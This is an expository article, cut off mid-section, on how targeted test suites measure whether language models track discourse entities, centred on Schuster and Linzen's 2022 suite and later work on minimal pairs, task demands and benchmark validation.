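# What a passed discourse test suite shows about a language model, and how training on similar examples inflates the score

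## Discourse entities and the tests built around them

A discourse entity is a person or thing that a text introduces and that later sentences can refer back to. In "Arthur owns a dog. It has a red collar", the first sentence introduces a dog, so "it" in the second can refer to that dog. Language models must also keep track of these entities to write coherent text. Over the past decade, linguists and computer scientists have built tests of how well they do this.

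Some of these tests are targeted evaluation suites, which are small sets of test items that isolate one linguistic ability, usually by changing one thing at a time. *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (Schuster and Linzen, 2022) presents such a suite for discourse entities and includes a short warning about how to interpret the scores.

### When a sentence introduces something

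English speakers usually introduce a new entity with an indefinite noun phrase ("a" or "an" with a noun), but such a phrase doesn't always introduce one. "It follows him everywhere he goes" makes sense after "Arthur owns a dog" but not after "Arthur doesn't own a dog".

The linguist Lauri Karttunen's *Discourse Referents*, a 1969 talk published in 1976, imagines a machine that reads a text and keeps a record for each individual mentioned. At each indefinite noun phrase, the machine must decide whether to open a new record. Karttunen proposed that the phrase establishes a "discourse referent", his name for a discourse entity, if and only if a later pronoun or a phrase like "the dog" can properly refer back to it. He treated this as a question about language, not about what exists. The machine should open a record for "Bill saw a unicorn", which can be followed by a remark about the unicorn's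 gold mane, but not for "Bill didn't see a unicorn".

Negation is only one of the expressions that matter. The table gives four contrasts that Karttunen described, with example sentences from Schuster and Linzen.

| Expression | Introduces an entity | Usually introduces none | Continuation that suits only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| negation | Arthur owns a dog | Arthur doesn't own a dog | and it follows him everywhere he goes |
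| "want to" | Mary got a pet rat | Mary wants to get a pet rat | and it is very loud at night |
| "fail to" | Sue managed to write a book | Sue failed to write a book | It was a real page-turner |
| "doubt" | I know that Michael baked a cake | I doubt that Michael baked a cake | It was delicious |

In all four rows, an indefinite phrase in an affirmative clause introduces an entity when the speaker asserts, implies or presupposes that the clause is true. "Managed to write a book" implies that Sue wrote one, while "failed to" implies that she did not. "Know" presupposes that the clause after it is true, but "doubt" does not. "Want" describes something that has not happened yet.

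The rule depends on what the whole sentence implies, so looking for negative words is not a reliable way to apply it. "John didn't fail to find an answer" has two negative elements but still introduces an answer. Karttunen (2007) gave a harder case in *Word Play*, a look back at this work. "Bill failed to prevent John from taking a picture" entails that John took one, and a later sentence can describe the picture. A reader or model that had only learned to associate "failed" with missing things would get this wrong.

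Even the negative case has exceptions. "Mary didn't find a mistake. It was in the footnote" is acceptable if the speaker has a specific mistake in mind, so that the first sentence means "there was a mistake which Mary did not find". Schuster and Linzen largely set such readings aside, on the ground that listeners generally don't arrive at them without further context. Karttunen also noticed that some entities can be referred to only within a limited context. In "John wants to catch a fish and eat it for supper", the word "it" is fine, although no fish exists yet. Outside the wish, "Do you see the fish over there?" makes no sense because there is no fish to refer to. People who write test items have to choose continuations that neither kind of exception makes acceptable.

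### From probabilities to a test

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words.) The probability of a continuation, the text that follows a given context, is the product of the probabilities of its words.

Researchers often work with surprisal instead, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, used logarithms to base 2, which gives surprisal in bits:

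S(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding text)

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. The measure comes from the study of human reading. Surprisal theory, as summarized in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), holds that the effort a person spends on a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. Futrell and colleagues therefore treated a model's surprisal as the counterpart of a person's reading time and borrowed psychologists' method of comparing matched sentences.

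Futrell and colleagues tested four language models on 32 items like "When the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle". People tend to read "the vet" as the thing the dog scratched, and stumble at "took off". A comma after "scratched" prevents this, and all four models had higher surprisal at "took off" without the comma. The researchers then replaced "scratched" with "struggled", which cannot take an object and so ought to prevent the misreading by itself. Only the two models with the most training data showed a clearly smaller effect with "struggled", a difference between the models that the comma test alone would have missed.

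Such comparisons rest on minimal pairs: two test items that differ in one respect only, so that a difference in the model's response can be traced to it. The raw probability of one sentence means little, for a reason that Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out formally. They write the probability of a string of words s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

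where m is a message somebody might want to convey, g is 1 if the wording follows the grammar and 0 if it contains an error, and the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. A string can be improbable because its grammar is bad or because hardly anyone would want to say such a thing. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, gave higher surprisal to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. If the two members of a pair convey nearly the same message, that factor roughly cancels and the difference in grammar remains.

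Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. If models cannot, and no cutoff in probability separates good sentences from bad, they count that as a difference from humans. Hu and colleagues reply that their equation predicts the missing cutoff, since the likelihood of the message affects probability much more than grammar does across unrelated sentences. Their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported the equation's predictions, including that differences in probability within a pair correlate with differences in human judgments. The reply justifies comparing sentences in pairs, but it does not show that a model which passes is doing what people do.

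To say whether a sentence is acceptable when asked outright, a model also needs to know what "acceptable" or "grammatical" means and how to answer a question. Requirements like these, beyond the ability being tested, are called task demands. Hu and colleagues argue that testing models with such direct questions systematically underestimates what they have learned.

For discourse entities the pair consists of two contexts, and the continuation stays the same. Take "John owns a dog" and "John doesn't own a dog", each followed by "It has a red collar". If a model is sensitive to the contrast, then

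P(It has a red collar | John owns a dog) > P(It has a red collar | John doesn't own a dog).

However, the two probabilities come from different distributions. One context may make an unrelated continuation so likely that it leaves little probability for any other, including the remark about the collar. Schuster and Linzen therefore added a neutral control continuation, "It is not a big deal", and measured the probability of the remark relative to it.

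### Broad benchmarks and targeted suites

Before 2022 the most extensive evidence on models and discourse entities came from a very different kind of test. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) collected 10,022 passages from unpublished novels, each about 75 words long, in which the task is to guess the last word. They kept a passage only if two people in succession guessed the word from the whole passage and nobody guessed it from the final sentence alone. About one candidate in 25 met both conditions. In one passage, a woman tells a man that he only has to click the shutter, and the word to guess is "camera", which he takes in the final sentence after throwing away his cigarette.

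The passages in LAMBADA are natural, and solving them requires attention to more than the last sentence. They also test many abilities at once. Nearly half of the missing words are proper names, and over 80% of the passages contain the missing word earlier in the text. Other items require linking a shutter to a camera or knowing that coffee goes with breakfast. The models of 2016 got less than 1% right, partly because Paperno and colleagues had discarded every passage that was easy for simpler language models. A LAMBADA score is useful for following general progress, but as Schuster and Linzen point out, it doesn't show in which contexts a model loses track of an entity. A targeted suite can show this, but it covers very little of what readers do.

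### The boxes task

A model has to recognize when a sentence introduces something and then keep track of how that thing changes as the text goes on. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) tests the second ability. Each scenario describes seven boxes and their contents, with at most three objects to a box, and then lists up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the ...".

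A reader can work through a short scenario in this format by hand. Before its four operations, Box 0 contains the key, Box 1 the book and the bell, Box 2 the cup, Box 3 the hat, Box 4 the map and the rope, Box 5 the drum and Box 6 the egg.

| Operation | Box 1 now contains |
|---|---|
| Put the coin into Box 1. | the book, the bell, the coin |
| Move the bell from Box 1 to Box 3. | the book, the coin |
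| Remove the book from Box 1. | the coin |
| Move the rope from Box 4 to Box 1. | the coin, the rope |

The right completion is "the coin and the rope". Repeating the opening description gives "the book and the bell", and listing every object the text mentions with Box 1 gives four objects, two of them wrong. Kim and Schuster counted an answer as correct only if it named every object in the box and no others, in any order. They asked about all seven boxes at the start and again after each of the twelve operations, for a total of 91 test items per scenario.

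"Entity Tracking in Language Models" uses boxes and random objects because in a recipe, a model could guess that the eggs end up in a bowl without following the text. It also leaves out any operation that simply empties a box, since that instruction would give away the box's state whatever had come before.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) describes the boxes task as the most influential earlier evaluation of entity tracking. It argues that moving objects among numbered boxes is unlike following a story, and reports that models do far better on story-like text than the earlier results suggested. The 2022 suite and the boxes task are both called tests of entity tracking, but the 2022 suite tests whether a model recognizes that an entity exists in the discourse, while the boxes task tests whether it can follow what happens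 to entities already known to exist.

### How a model comes by its answers

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it predicts the next word throughout a very large body of text. Its developers adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to lower the surprisal of the words that actually follow. GPT-3, the largest model that Schuster and Linzen tested, had a training set of about 500 billion tokens. The tests described above use the same next-word probabilities that pretraining adjusts, so any training text that resembles a test item can change the score on that item.

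Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5, a much smaller model than GPT-3, on 990 boxes scenarios. Researchers can instead put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This leaves the weights unchanged. In another experiment, Kim and Schuster gave models an instruction and two solved scenarios, mainly to show the format of the answer, though such examples may also reveal something about how to solve the task.

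A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal states, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Training the probe doesn't change the model. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas used a probe to predict the contents of beakers after a series of pourings. If a probe predicts well, the information may have been present in the model, or it may have come from the probe's own training. Schuster and Linzen raised this objection to the 2021 study, whose probe had been trained on examples similar to those in the test.

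### The 2022 warning

In the ethics statement at the end of their paper, Schuster and Linzen wrote that they considered the main risk of their work to be that people would use the suite to make overstated claims about models. If a future model reached very high or even perfect accuracy, readers might take that as evidence of human-like ability. Schuster and Linzen cautioned that high accuracy is "a necessary but not necessarily sufficient requirement" for human-like entity tracking.

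They also warned that models fine-tuned on similar examples would probably do a lot better on the suite, and said researchers should therefore use it only for out-of-domain evaluation, in which the model has had no such training. They had tested only models trained on English, and added that models trained on other languages might track entities differently.

Schuster and Linzen described the effect of fine-tuning as likely but ran no experiment on it. They also did not say how closely a training example must resemble a test item to count as similar, or argue for their claim that a high score is necessary.

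## The 2022 suite and its results

The suite consists of two experiments, which Schuster and Linzen ran on the same five OpenAI models. Four were versions of GPT-2, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The fifth was the largest GPT-3, which outside researchers estimated to have about 175 billion parameters. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020, so the scores below are for older models. Schuster and Linzen also included human participants in each experiment and used their choices to check the test sentences.

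### Experiment 1: one noun phrase per context

Schuster and Linzen wrote 16 short base contexts by hand, because sentences generated automatically from a grammar can make no sense. Each context has its own nouns and verbs, which limits the influence of any single word. They combined each context with the four contrasts already described (negation, "want to", "know" against "doubt", "manage to" against "fail to"), which gives 64 items.

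Each item consists of two contexts and two continuations. In one negation item, the contexts are "Michael baked a cake" and "Michael didn't bake a cake". The referential continuation, "and it was the best thing at the picnic", refers back to the cake. The neutral control, "and it's not a big deal", suits both contexts because its "it" doesn't refer to a cake. Tests of grammar usually compare the surprisal of a single word. Schuster and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole continuations, because "it" occurs in both and only the rest of the clause shows whether "it" refers to the cake.

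The control guards against contexts that make some unrelated remark so likely that little probability remains for anything else. In the invented numbers below, "John owns a dog" is such a context.

| | After "John owns a dog" | After "John doesn't own a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| P(It has a red collar) | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| P(It is not a big deal) | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Relative probability of the collar remark | 0.67 | 0.25 |

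A comparison of the raw probabilities in the top row would count this item as a failure. Schuster and Linzen instead divided the probability of the referential continuation R by the sum of the probabilities of R and the neutral control N. A model passes an item if

P(R | C₁) / [P(R | C₁) + P(N | C₁)] > P(R | C₂) / [P(R | C₂) + P(N | C₂)]

where C₁ is the context that introduces the entity and C₂ is the one that doesn't. In the table, 0.67 is greater than 0.25, so the item counts as a pass.

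It is less clear how much the correction matters in practice. Schuster and Linzen presented the problem as a theoretical possibility. Zhu and Frank (2024), whose *LIEDER* suite builds on this one, found the same pattern with raw probabilities as with the relative formula.

### Results of Experiment 1

On three of the four contrasts (negation, "want to", and "managed" against "failed"), GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed the expected pattern on almost all items. On "know" against "doubt", all five models performed at about chance. With only 16 items per contrast, a score of 8 is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

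To check the test items, Schuster and Linzen recruited native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Ten people read each context with both continuations and picked the one that "makes more sense". For negation and for "managed" against "failed", the results matched the theory's predictions on every item. People overwhelmingly chose the referential continuation when the context had introduced an entity and the neutral one when it hadn't.

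The human results for "want to" and "doubt" were much less consistent. On average, people's choices still went in the expected direction, but on several items they chose the referential continuation just as often, or more often, after the context that introduces no entity. These choices had sensible explanations. After "Michael wants to bake a cake", some participants commented that they had read the past tense in "it was the best thing" as a mistake, since "it will be the best thing" would be fine. With "doubt", many seemed to read the continuation as a reason. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", the remark "It is very noisy at night" can explain why Carla would not have wanted one.

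So for half of the contrasts, Experiment 1 has no clear human standard to compare a model with. Human confusion over the same sentences doesn't seem to explain why the models were at chance on "know" and "doubt", because Schuster and Linzen checked item by item and found that the models' errors didn't match the human ones. The models also differed from one another. All five gave the same result on under 33% of the items, or at most five of the sixteen.

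Even the good scores in Experiment 1 have two possible explanations. A model may have combined "didn't" with "a cake" and inferred that there is no cake to refer to. Or it may have learned from its training text that clauses with a negation, a "want" or a "fail" often come before an "it" that refers to nothing in particular, as in "it's not a big deal".

An item passes whenever the ratio of P(R) to P(N) is higher after the context that introduces an entity than after the negation. The ratio can drop after a negation because the remark about the cake becomes less probable, which is the effect the item is meant to test. It can also drop because the neutral control becomes more probable while the probability of the remark doesn't change. The formula can't distinguish these two cases, so a model that had only learned to follow negation with "it's not a big deal" would pass.

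### Experiment 2: two noun phrases per context

Schuster and Linzen designed Experiment 2 to rule out this shortcut and to fix the items that had confused people. Every context now contains two indefinite noun phrases with different operators, for example "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". After this context, a model should assign a higher probability to "The dog follows him wherever he goes" than to "The cat follows him wherever he goes".

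Both continuations now follow the same context, so their probabilities come from a single distribution and the experiment needs no control sentence. A model could pass Experiment 1 by linking negation with an empty "it", but that link favors neither continuation here, because the context always contains both a negation (or its counterpart in the other contrasts) and an affirmative clause, and both continuations begin with "The". Both continuations are also on topic, unlike the vague "it's not a big deal", so Schuster and Linzen had reason to expect more consistent answers from people.

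The suite also includes a reversed comparison, in which the continuations mention one of the nouns but don't refer back to anything in the context. After "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", the sentence "The cat that he liked had been adopted by someone else" is fine because it introduces a new cat. "The dog that he liked had been adopted by someone else" is odd because John has a dog and the sentence seems to be about a different one. The correct continuation therefore uses "cat", the noun that didn't introduce anything in the context.

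The mirror-image items rule out another shortcut. A model that gives higher probability to whichever noun appeared in the affirmative clause would get every ordinary item right without understanding the continuation, but it would get every mirror-image item wrong.

The suite again has 16 base contexts and four contrasts. Schuster and Linzen wrote four versions of each context for each contrast by swapping the two nouns and swapping the order of the two operators, which gives 256 contexts. Each of these has one ordinary and one mirror-image comparison, so the suite has 512 items.

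In Experiment 2, people responded as the theory predicts on nearly all items, for all four contrasts and both kinds of continuation. The problems with "want to" and "doubt" in Experiment 1 therefore came mainly from the sentences used there, and all four contrasts in Experiment 2 allow a fair comparison between models and people.

Every model performed below the human level. On the ordinary items, all the models except the smallest GPT-2 were above chance on three of the four contrasts, but only GPT-3 was significantly above chance on "want to". The GPT-2 models did worse on the mirror-image items, where most of them were at chance. On the mirror-image negation items, the smallest GPT-2 leaned toward the wrong noun, the one whose entity the context had already introduced, as the affirmative-clause shortcut would predict. GPT-3 was above chance on all four contrasts. Schuster and Linzen did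 not find the lower scores surprising, because a mirror-image item requires a model both to work out which noun introduced something and to recognize that the continuation is about something else.

Size made a consistent difference. The smallest GPT-2 was the worst throughout and GPT-3 the best.

### Getting all four orders right

The 512 items come in sets of four that contain the same words in different arrangements. Schuster and Linzen used these sets to measure systematicity, which means answering correctly however the same words and operators are ordered. Under their stricter score, a set counts as correct only if the model gets all four items right.

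The difference between the two scores is clearest for a model that always favors one word. The table shows the four contexts of one set, with the continuation "The shirt is blue" or "The hat is blue". One imaginary model always gives higher probability to the sentence about the shirt. Another always favors the most recent noun in the context.

| Context | Right noun | Always "shirt" | Always the last noun |
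|---|---|---|---|
| Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat. | shirt | right | wrong |
| Mary found a hat at the store but she didn't find a shirt. | hat | wrong | wrong |
| Mary didn't find a shirt at the store but she found a hat. | hat | wrong | right |
| Mary didn't find a hat at the store but she found a shirt. | shirt | right | right |

Each model gets two of the four contexts right, so it scores 50% when Schuster and Linzen count item by item and 0% on the strict measure, which requires all four to be right. The same would happen with any other set, because each noun is the right answer in exactly two of its four contexts. The mirror-image items only swap the right and wrong answers, so both results stay the same.

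Random guessing could also produce a 50% score, but it would give a different strict score of about 6%, because a guessing model would get a whole set right one time in sixteen. Occasional mistakes lower the strict score sharply. A model that got 84% of items right, with errors falling at random, would complete only about half of the sets.

All the models did much worse on the strict measure, and the larger ones again did better than the smaller ones. Zhu and Frank describe GPT-3's strict score as barely above 50%, with the other models lower.

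Some of the failures were of the "always shirt" kind, in which a model favored the same noun in all four contexts, regardless of what each had introduced. This happened in 52.3% of sets for the smallest GPT-2, 43.8% for the next smallest, and 7% for GPT-3.

The figures 52.3 and 43.8 also appear in the paper's results for sampled text, described below, for GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2. Both are possible percentages of the suite's 128 sets (67 and 56 sets), and Schuster and Linzen also state in the text that the smallest GPT-2 did this more than half the time. The repetition may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error.

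GPT-3 failed about half of the sets under the strict score but had a fixed favorite noun on only 7%, so a fixed favorite explains little of its difficulty. Zhu and Frank reanalyzed the 2022 data and found another part of the explanation. The models did better when the clause that introduced the entity came right before the continuation, as in the bottom two rows of the table, than when the other clause came between them. The effect was significant for the negation items alone (p = 0.016) and across all four contrasts (p < 0.001). A model with a mild version of this tendency could score decently by item and still fail many complete sets, always in the same two orders.

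That tendency may not be unique to language models. In an experiment with their own sentences, Zhu and Frank found that people, too, gave better ratings on most items when the entity had been mentioned more recently. But in the 2022 experiment, people chose the right noun almost every time, regardless of the order.

### What the models wrote themselves

Both experiments measure the probability a model assigns to sentences that Schuster and Linzen chose. A model might give both sentences in a pair very low probability and so rarely produce either. Its preference between them would then be weak evidence about the text it produces, and the suite could underestimate the model.

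Schuster and Linzen therefore also had the two largest models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-3, write their own continuations. They sampled one sentence from each model for each context in Experiment 2. Each sentence began with "The" because that opening made references to the context much more common. A linguistics graduate student who didn't know the study's purpose marked which expressions probably referred back to one of the two noun phrases.

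Some of GPT-3's sentences were what a person might write. After a context in which Carolyn didn't write her parents a card but wrote them a letter, GPT-3 added that the letter was long and full of details about the cruise. Other sentences didn't fit the context. After "Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag", GPT-3 continued with "The bag is not stuffed", although Chris hadn't knitted a bag.

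| Model | Referred to something the context introduced | Referred to something the context did not introduce |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 43.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3 | 52.3% | 21.1% |

Both models referred to real discourse entities at least about twice as often as to missing ones, so they were sensitive to the operators. But over 20% of the expressions referred to something the context had never introduced. GPT-3 was hardly better than GPT-2 XL on this measure, although it was far ahead on the strict score. The comparison is rough because Schuster and Linzen used a different sampling method for each model.

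They also didn't have people continue the same contexts, so there is no human rate to compare with the 20%. People would presumably write some such sentences, since "Mary wants to get a bird. The bird would have to live in the kitchen" is perfectly good English even though the bird doesn't exist. The reference to the bag that is not stuffed is hard to defend.

Ordinary readers could easily miss errors like these. Schuster and Linzen cite a 2021 study by Elizabeth Clark and colleagues in which untrained crowdworkers could not tell stories by GPT-3 from stories by people. Schuster and Linzen present their suite as a complement to human evaluation of this sort, because it detected a gap that the crowdworkers did not.

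### What Schuster and Linzen concluded in 2022

Schuster and Linzen mainly concluded that the models were sensitive to what a sentence introduces but did not combine operators with noun phrases the way people do. They connected this with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument that a model trained only on text, with no access to meanings or intentions, can never understand language as humans do. Schuster and Linzen thought their results showed that language models of the time struggled with human-like understanding, even of abstract words such as markers of negation. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had these difficulties despite having seen vastly more language than any child, and they took this as a sign that people and models learn differently.

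Given GPT-3's modest performance, they also thought more training data was unlikely to lead to human-like processing of discourse entities. They expected more from building an explicit memory for entities into the model, training on sentences that linguists had annotated with their meanings, or letting a model learn in settings where words like "dog" have something to refer to.

The results give only weak support to that forecast. Larger models were more systematic in every comparison that Schuster and Linzen describe, and they noted this trend. The four GPT-2 models were trained on the same text, an estimated 8 billion tokens, so the differences among them must have come from size. GPT-3 was both larger and trained on about sixty times as much text. Nothing in the data indicated that the improvement was about to stop.

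Later results on a simpler comparison also suggest improvement. In Zhu and Frank's suite, all seven newer models, from Meta's Llama series and OpenAI, almost always gave "The dog is very cute" a higher probability when one person in the context owned a dog than when nobody did. But those items contain only one noun, so they don't test the choice between two nouns, where GPT-2 and GPT-3 did worst.

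### No known run on current models

Nobody appears to have published a run of a 2025 or 2026 model on the 2022 suite, so its scores stop at the level of GPT-3. One reason is that the method requires the probability of a continuation that the tester supplies, such as "The hat is blue", and some APIs don't provide it. Zhu and Frank reported in 2024 that they couldn't include OpenAI's more recent models because the API did not provide log probabilities for text in the prompt. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with GPT-4o in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, a study of related sentences with words like "every" and "either".

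The interface has an option, described in OpenAI's documentation, that returns the log probabilities of output tokens, the pieces of text the model generates. A tester can use these to calculate the probability the model assigned to its own sentence, but not to the tester's sentence about the hat.

A tester could get around this by showing a model both continuations and asking which makes more sense, as Schuster and Linzen did with their human participants. But that would be a different test with added task demands, and its scores would not be comparable with those from 2022.

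The original GPT-3 results can't be repeated through OpenAI either. OpenAI's list of model retirements, *Deprecations*, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for "davinci", the GPT-3 model in the 2022 experiments, and davinci-002 as the recommended replacement. Zhu and Frank used davinci-002 and a smaller model, babbage-002, in their own study, and OpenAI scheduled both for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

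Models with downloadable weights can still be tested, because users can compute the probability of any text. Zhu and colleagues did this with four Llama 3 models, using their own sentences. The GPT-2 models are also downloadable, and the 2022 items, human data and code are public, so a researcher could run the suite on a current open model and check the GPT-2 scores at the same time.

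## Is a high score necessary?

When Schuster and Linzen wrote that high accuracy on their suite is necessary for human-like entity tracking, they were also making a claim about failure. If a high score is necessary, then a model with a low score does not track entities the way people do. A defender of the claim needs three premises:

1. A model with the ability would respond to the test items as people do.
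2. The answers that the test counts as correct are the answers people give.
3. The way of measuring lets the ability show.

If all three are true, a low score means the model lacks the ability. If any of them is in doubt, the problem could be with either the model or the test.

The premise about behavior is nearly true by definition if "the ability" means the human-like ability, although the meaning of "human-like" is less clear for a model that makes fewer mistakes than people. The premises about the answer key and the measurement are factual claims about a particular test, and researchers have found tests for which each is false.

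### People and the answer key

People do not always give the answer that linguistic theory predicts. In Experiment 1 they gave different answers on several of the "want to" and "doubt" items, so a model that copied them exactly would have lost points there. Few readers can follow *centre embedding*, which puts one clause inside another, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that models which had done badly on a set of grammar questions scored at or near the maximum when researchers compared the probabilities of matched sentences. The exception was centre embedding, where people are also near chance, so a human-like score on those items would be about 50%.

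A claim about human-likeness therefore needs a pass mark based on people's answers, and two public sets of minimal pairs show how far below 100% that mark can be. For BLiMP, a widely used test of English grammar, about 20 people judged each of 348 pairs. For QFrBLiMP, its Quebec French counterpart, 12 native speakers judged each of 1,693 usable pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) reports that at most half of the judges chose the sentence marked correct in the answer key for 19 of the English pairs (5.5%) and 112 of the French pairs (6.6%).

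On average, 86% of the judges chose the intended sentence on the French set. A model that answered like a randomly chosen speaker would score about 86%, and one that always followed the majority would score about 93%. Either could count as human-like.

### When language models replace the human judges

Human judges are slow and cost money, so test builders are tempted to have language models check the answer key instead. Tang and Qu tested this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. Each model checked every pair in two ways, by choosing the better sentence and by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5. They compared these checks with panels of one, three or five people and scored both against the remaining human judges. The table gives some of the English results. A "disputed" pair is one whose answer key the remaining judges did not support.

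| Who checked the pairs | Agreement with the majority of the other judges | Disputed pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Five people, by majority | 93% | 44% |
| A model choosing between sentences | 94–95% | 9–20% |
| A model rating single sentences | 81–90% | 38–52% |

The high agreement in the third row is less impressive than it looks because almost 95% of the English answers are right. A checker that always accepted the answer key would agree with the majority about 95% of the time and find no disputed pairs. The models that rated single sentences found more disputed pairs, but they also flagged many good pairs.

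Tang and Qu then scored ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on both sets. They looked only at pairs whose answer key people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on pairs that Gemini's ratings had flagged as faulty than on pairs they had accepted. The gap went the same way in all 70 combinations of tested model and checker (three models each checking in two ways, plus a majority vote of the three). When a single human judge flagged the pairs, the gap was smaller, at 13.7 points.

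Deleting the flagged pairs would make the test easier for models. It raised the average score by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred a sentence with "copinages" to the same sentence with "plugs". Six of the seven checkers flagged the pair, and only two of the ten models gave the higher probability to the sentence people preferred. Deleting the flagged pairs would also leave some bad ones in the test. "James is pleasant to flee from" is supposed to be better than "James is apt to flee from", but the judges split evenly and no checker flagged the pair.

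Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, though they did not test this explanation. They repeated the experiment on a Dutch set with every choice fixed in advance and found a smaller gap of 13.4 points. However, the average score on the English and Dutch sets was the same whether Gemini or people did the filtering, and on the French set it was 3.4 points higher after Gemini's. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed.

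These sets test grammar, and people judged the items of the 2022 suite. But if only language models had checked a larger discourse suite, they would have partly shaped its answer key, and a low or high score on it would be weaker evidence of how a model compares with people.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Even with a good answer key, a test-taker can have an ability and still fail a test of it. Psychologists who study children have long dealt with this problem. A child may fail because the question was confusing or because there was too much to remember, and infants of six to nine months can't yet talk but look at objects that someone names. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish such task demands from difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while putting the same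 sum in a story adds demands that have nothing to do with arithmetic.

For language models, the best-known demand is having to answer a question about language. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives the example of "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after these words, or present the words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the same two words after the question. A model that answered such questions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

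Hu and Levy compared direct measurement of a model's probabilities with three styles of question on six models, from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to GPT-3.5. The models had to predict a word, choose the more plausible of two words, and judge the grammar of sentences shown singly or in pairs. Direct measurement gave the best results in all but a few cases, which were on the word tasks. The results of the two methods correlated less as the task and its wording moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

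The linguist Roni Katzir argues, by contrast, that a language model's errors directly reflect its competence. People who make a slip can recover if they have more time, but Katzir argues that extra time doesn't help a model. Hu and Levy reply that a model's competence is better judged by the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and that it may answer a question wrongly because it fails to use that information. They add that models sometimes correct their errors when the prompt contains examples or when they write out their reasoning first. Their reply is reasonable, because Katzir's point about time holds only for a single, immediate answer.

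Hu and Frank asked whether task demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On two reasoning tasks, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose from a list. On word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question with measuring its probabilities directly. The more demanding method generally gave lower scores, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This effect of size was statistically significant for three of the four tasks. The gap also shrank during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers released intermediate versions, abilities were detectable earlier with the less demanding method.

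The pattern has exceptions. The gap stayed about the same across the Pythia models, a family of open models trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the others. Neither the Pythia nor the OLMo models did appreciably better than chance when asked which of two sentences was grammatical, so the gap had little room to shrink on that task. The general pattern still means that a low score from a small model on a question-and-answer test is weaker evidence of a missing ability than the same score from a large one.

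All the models in that study were *base models*, which have had only pretraining. Most models that people use today have also had instruction tuning, further training to follow requests and hold a conversation. This complicates the advice to read probabilities. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that instruction tuning consistently lowers accuracy on grammatical pairs when researchers measure it from probabilities, while asking the model can reveal knowledge that the probabilities miss. One possible reason is that, after tuning, the probability of a bare sentence partly reflects how well it fits a conversation. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) describes a contrary result from a 2025 comparison by Song and colleagues, in which tuned models retained grammatical knowledge that they failed to express in chat.

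Some researchers doubt the probability method. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares the surprisal of ordinary sentences with that of other types, including rarer grammatical sentences and pragmatically odd ones, and reaches the conclusion in its title. If that is right, a model may fail a comparison because the words or situations are unusual, not because it lacks the ability being tested. A low score with only one of the two methods therefore doesn't reliably show that a tuned model lacks an ability, and a researcher who wants to claim this should find low scores with both.

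The 2022 suite has few task demands. It requires only probabilities, not answers, and all five models were base models. If anything, its procedure slightly favored the people, since each participant did two practice items and the models saw no examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists practice trials among the ways comparisons between people and models are often unequal.

### One chosen continuation

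A test based on probabilities still depends on the words the researcher chooses. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) showed that this choice can make scores too high or too low in tests of verb agreement, which usually used a few hand-picked verbs.

Suppose that English had only the verbs "be" and "exist", and that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gave these (invented) probabilities:

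| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.60 | is: 0.05 |
| exist | exist: 0.10 | exists: 0.25 |

A test that uses only "be" gives this model 100%. A test that counts every verb equally gives it 50%, because it gets "exist" wrong. The third possibility is to ask how often the model would produce a correct form:

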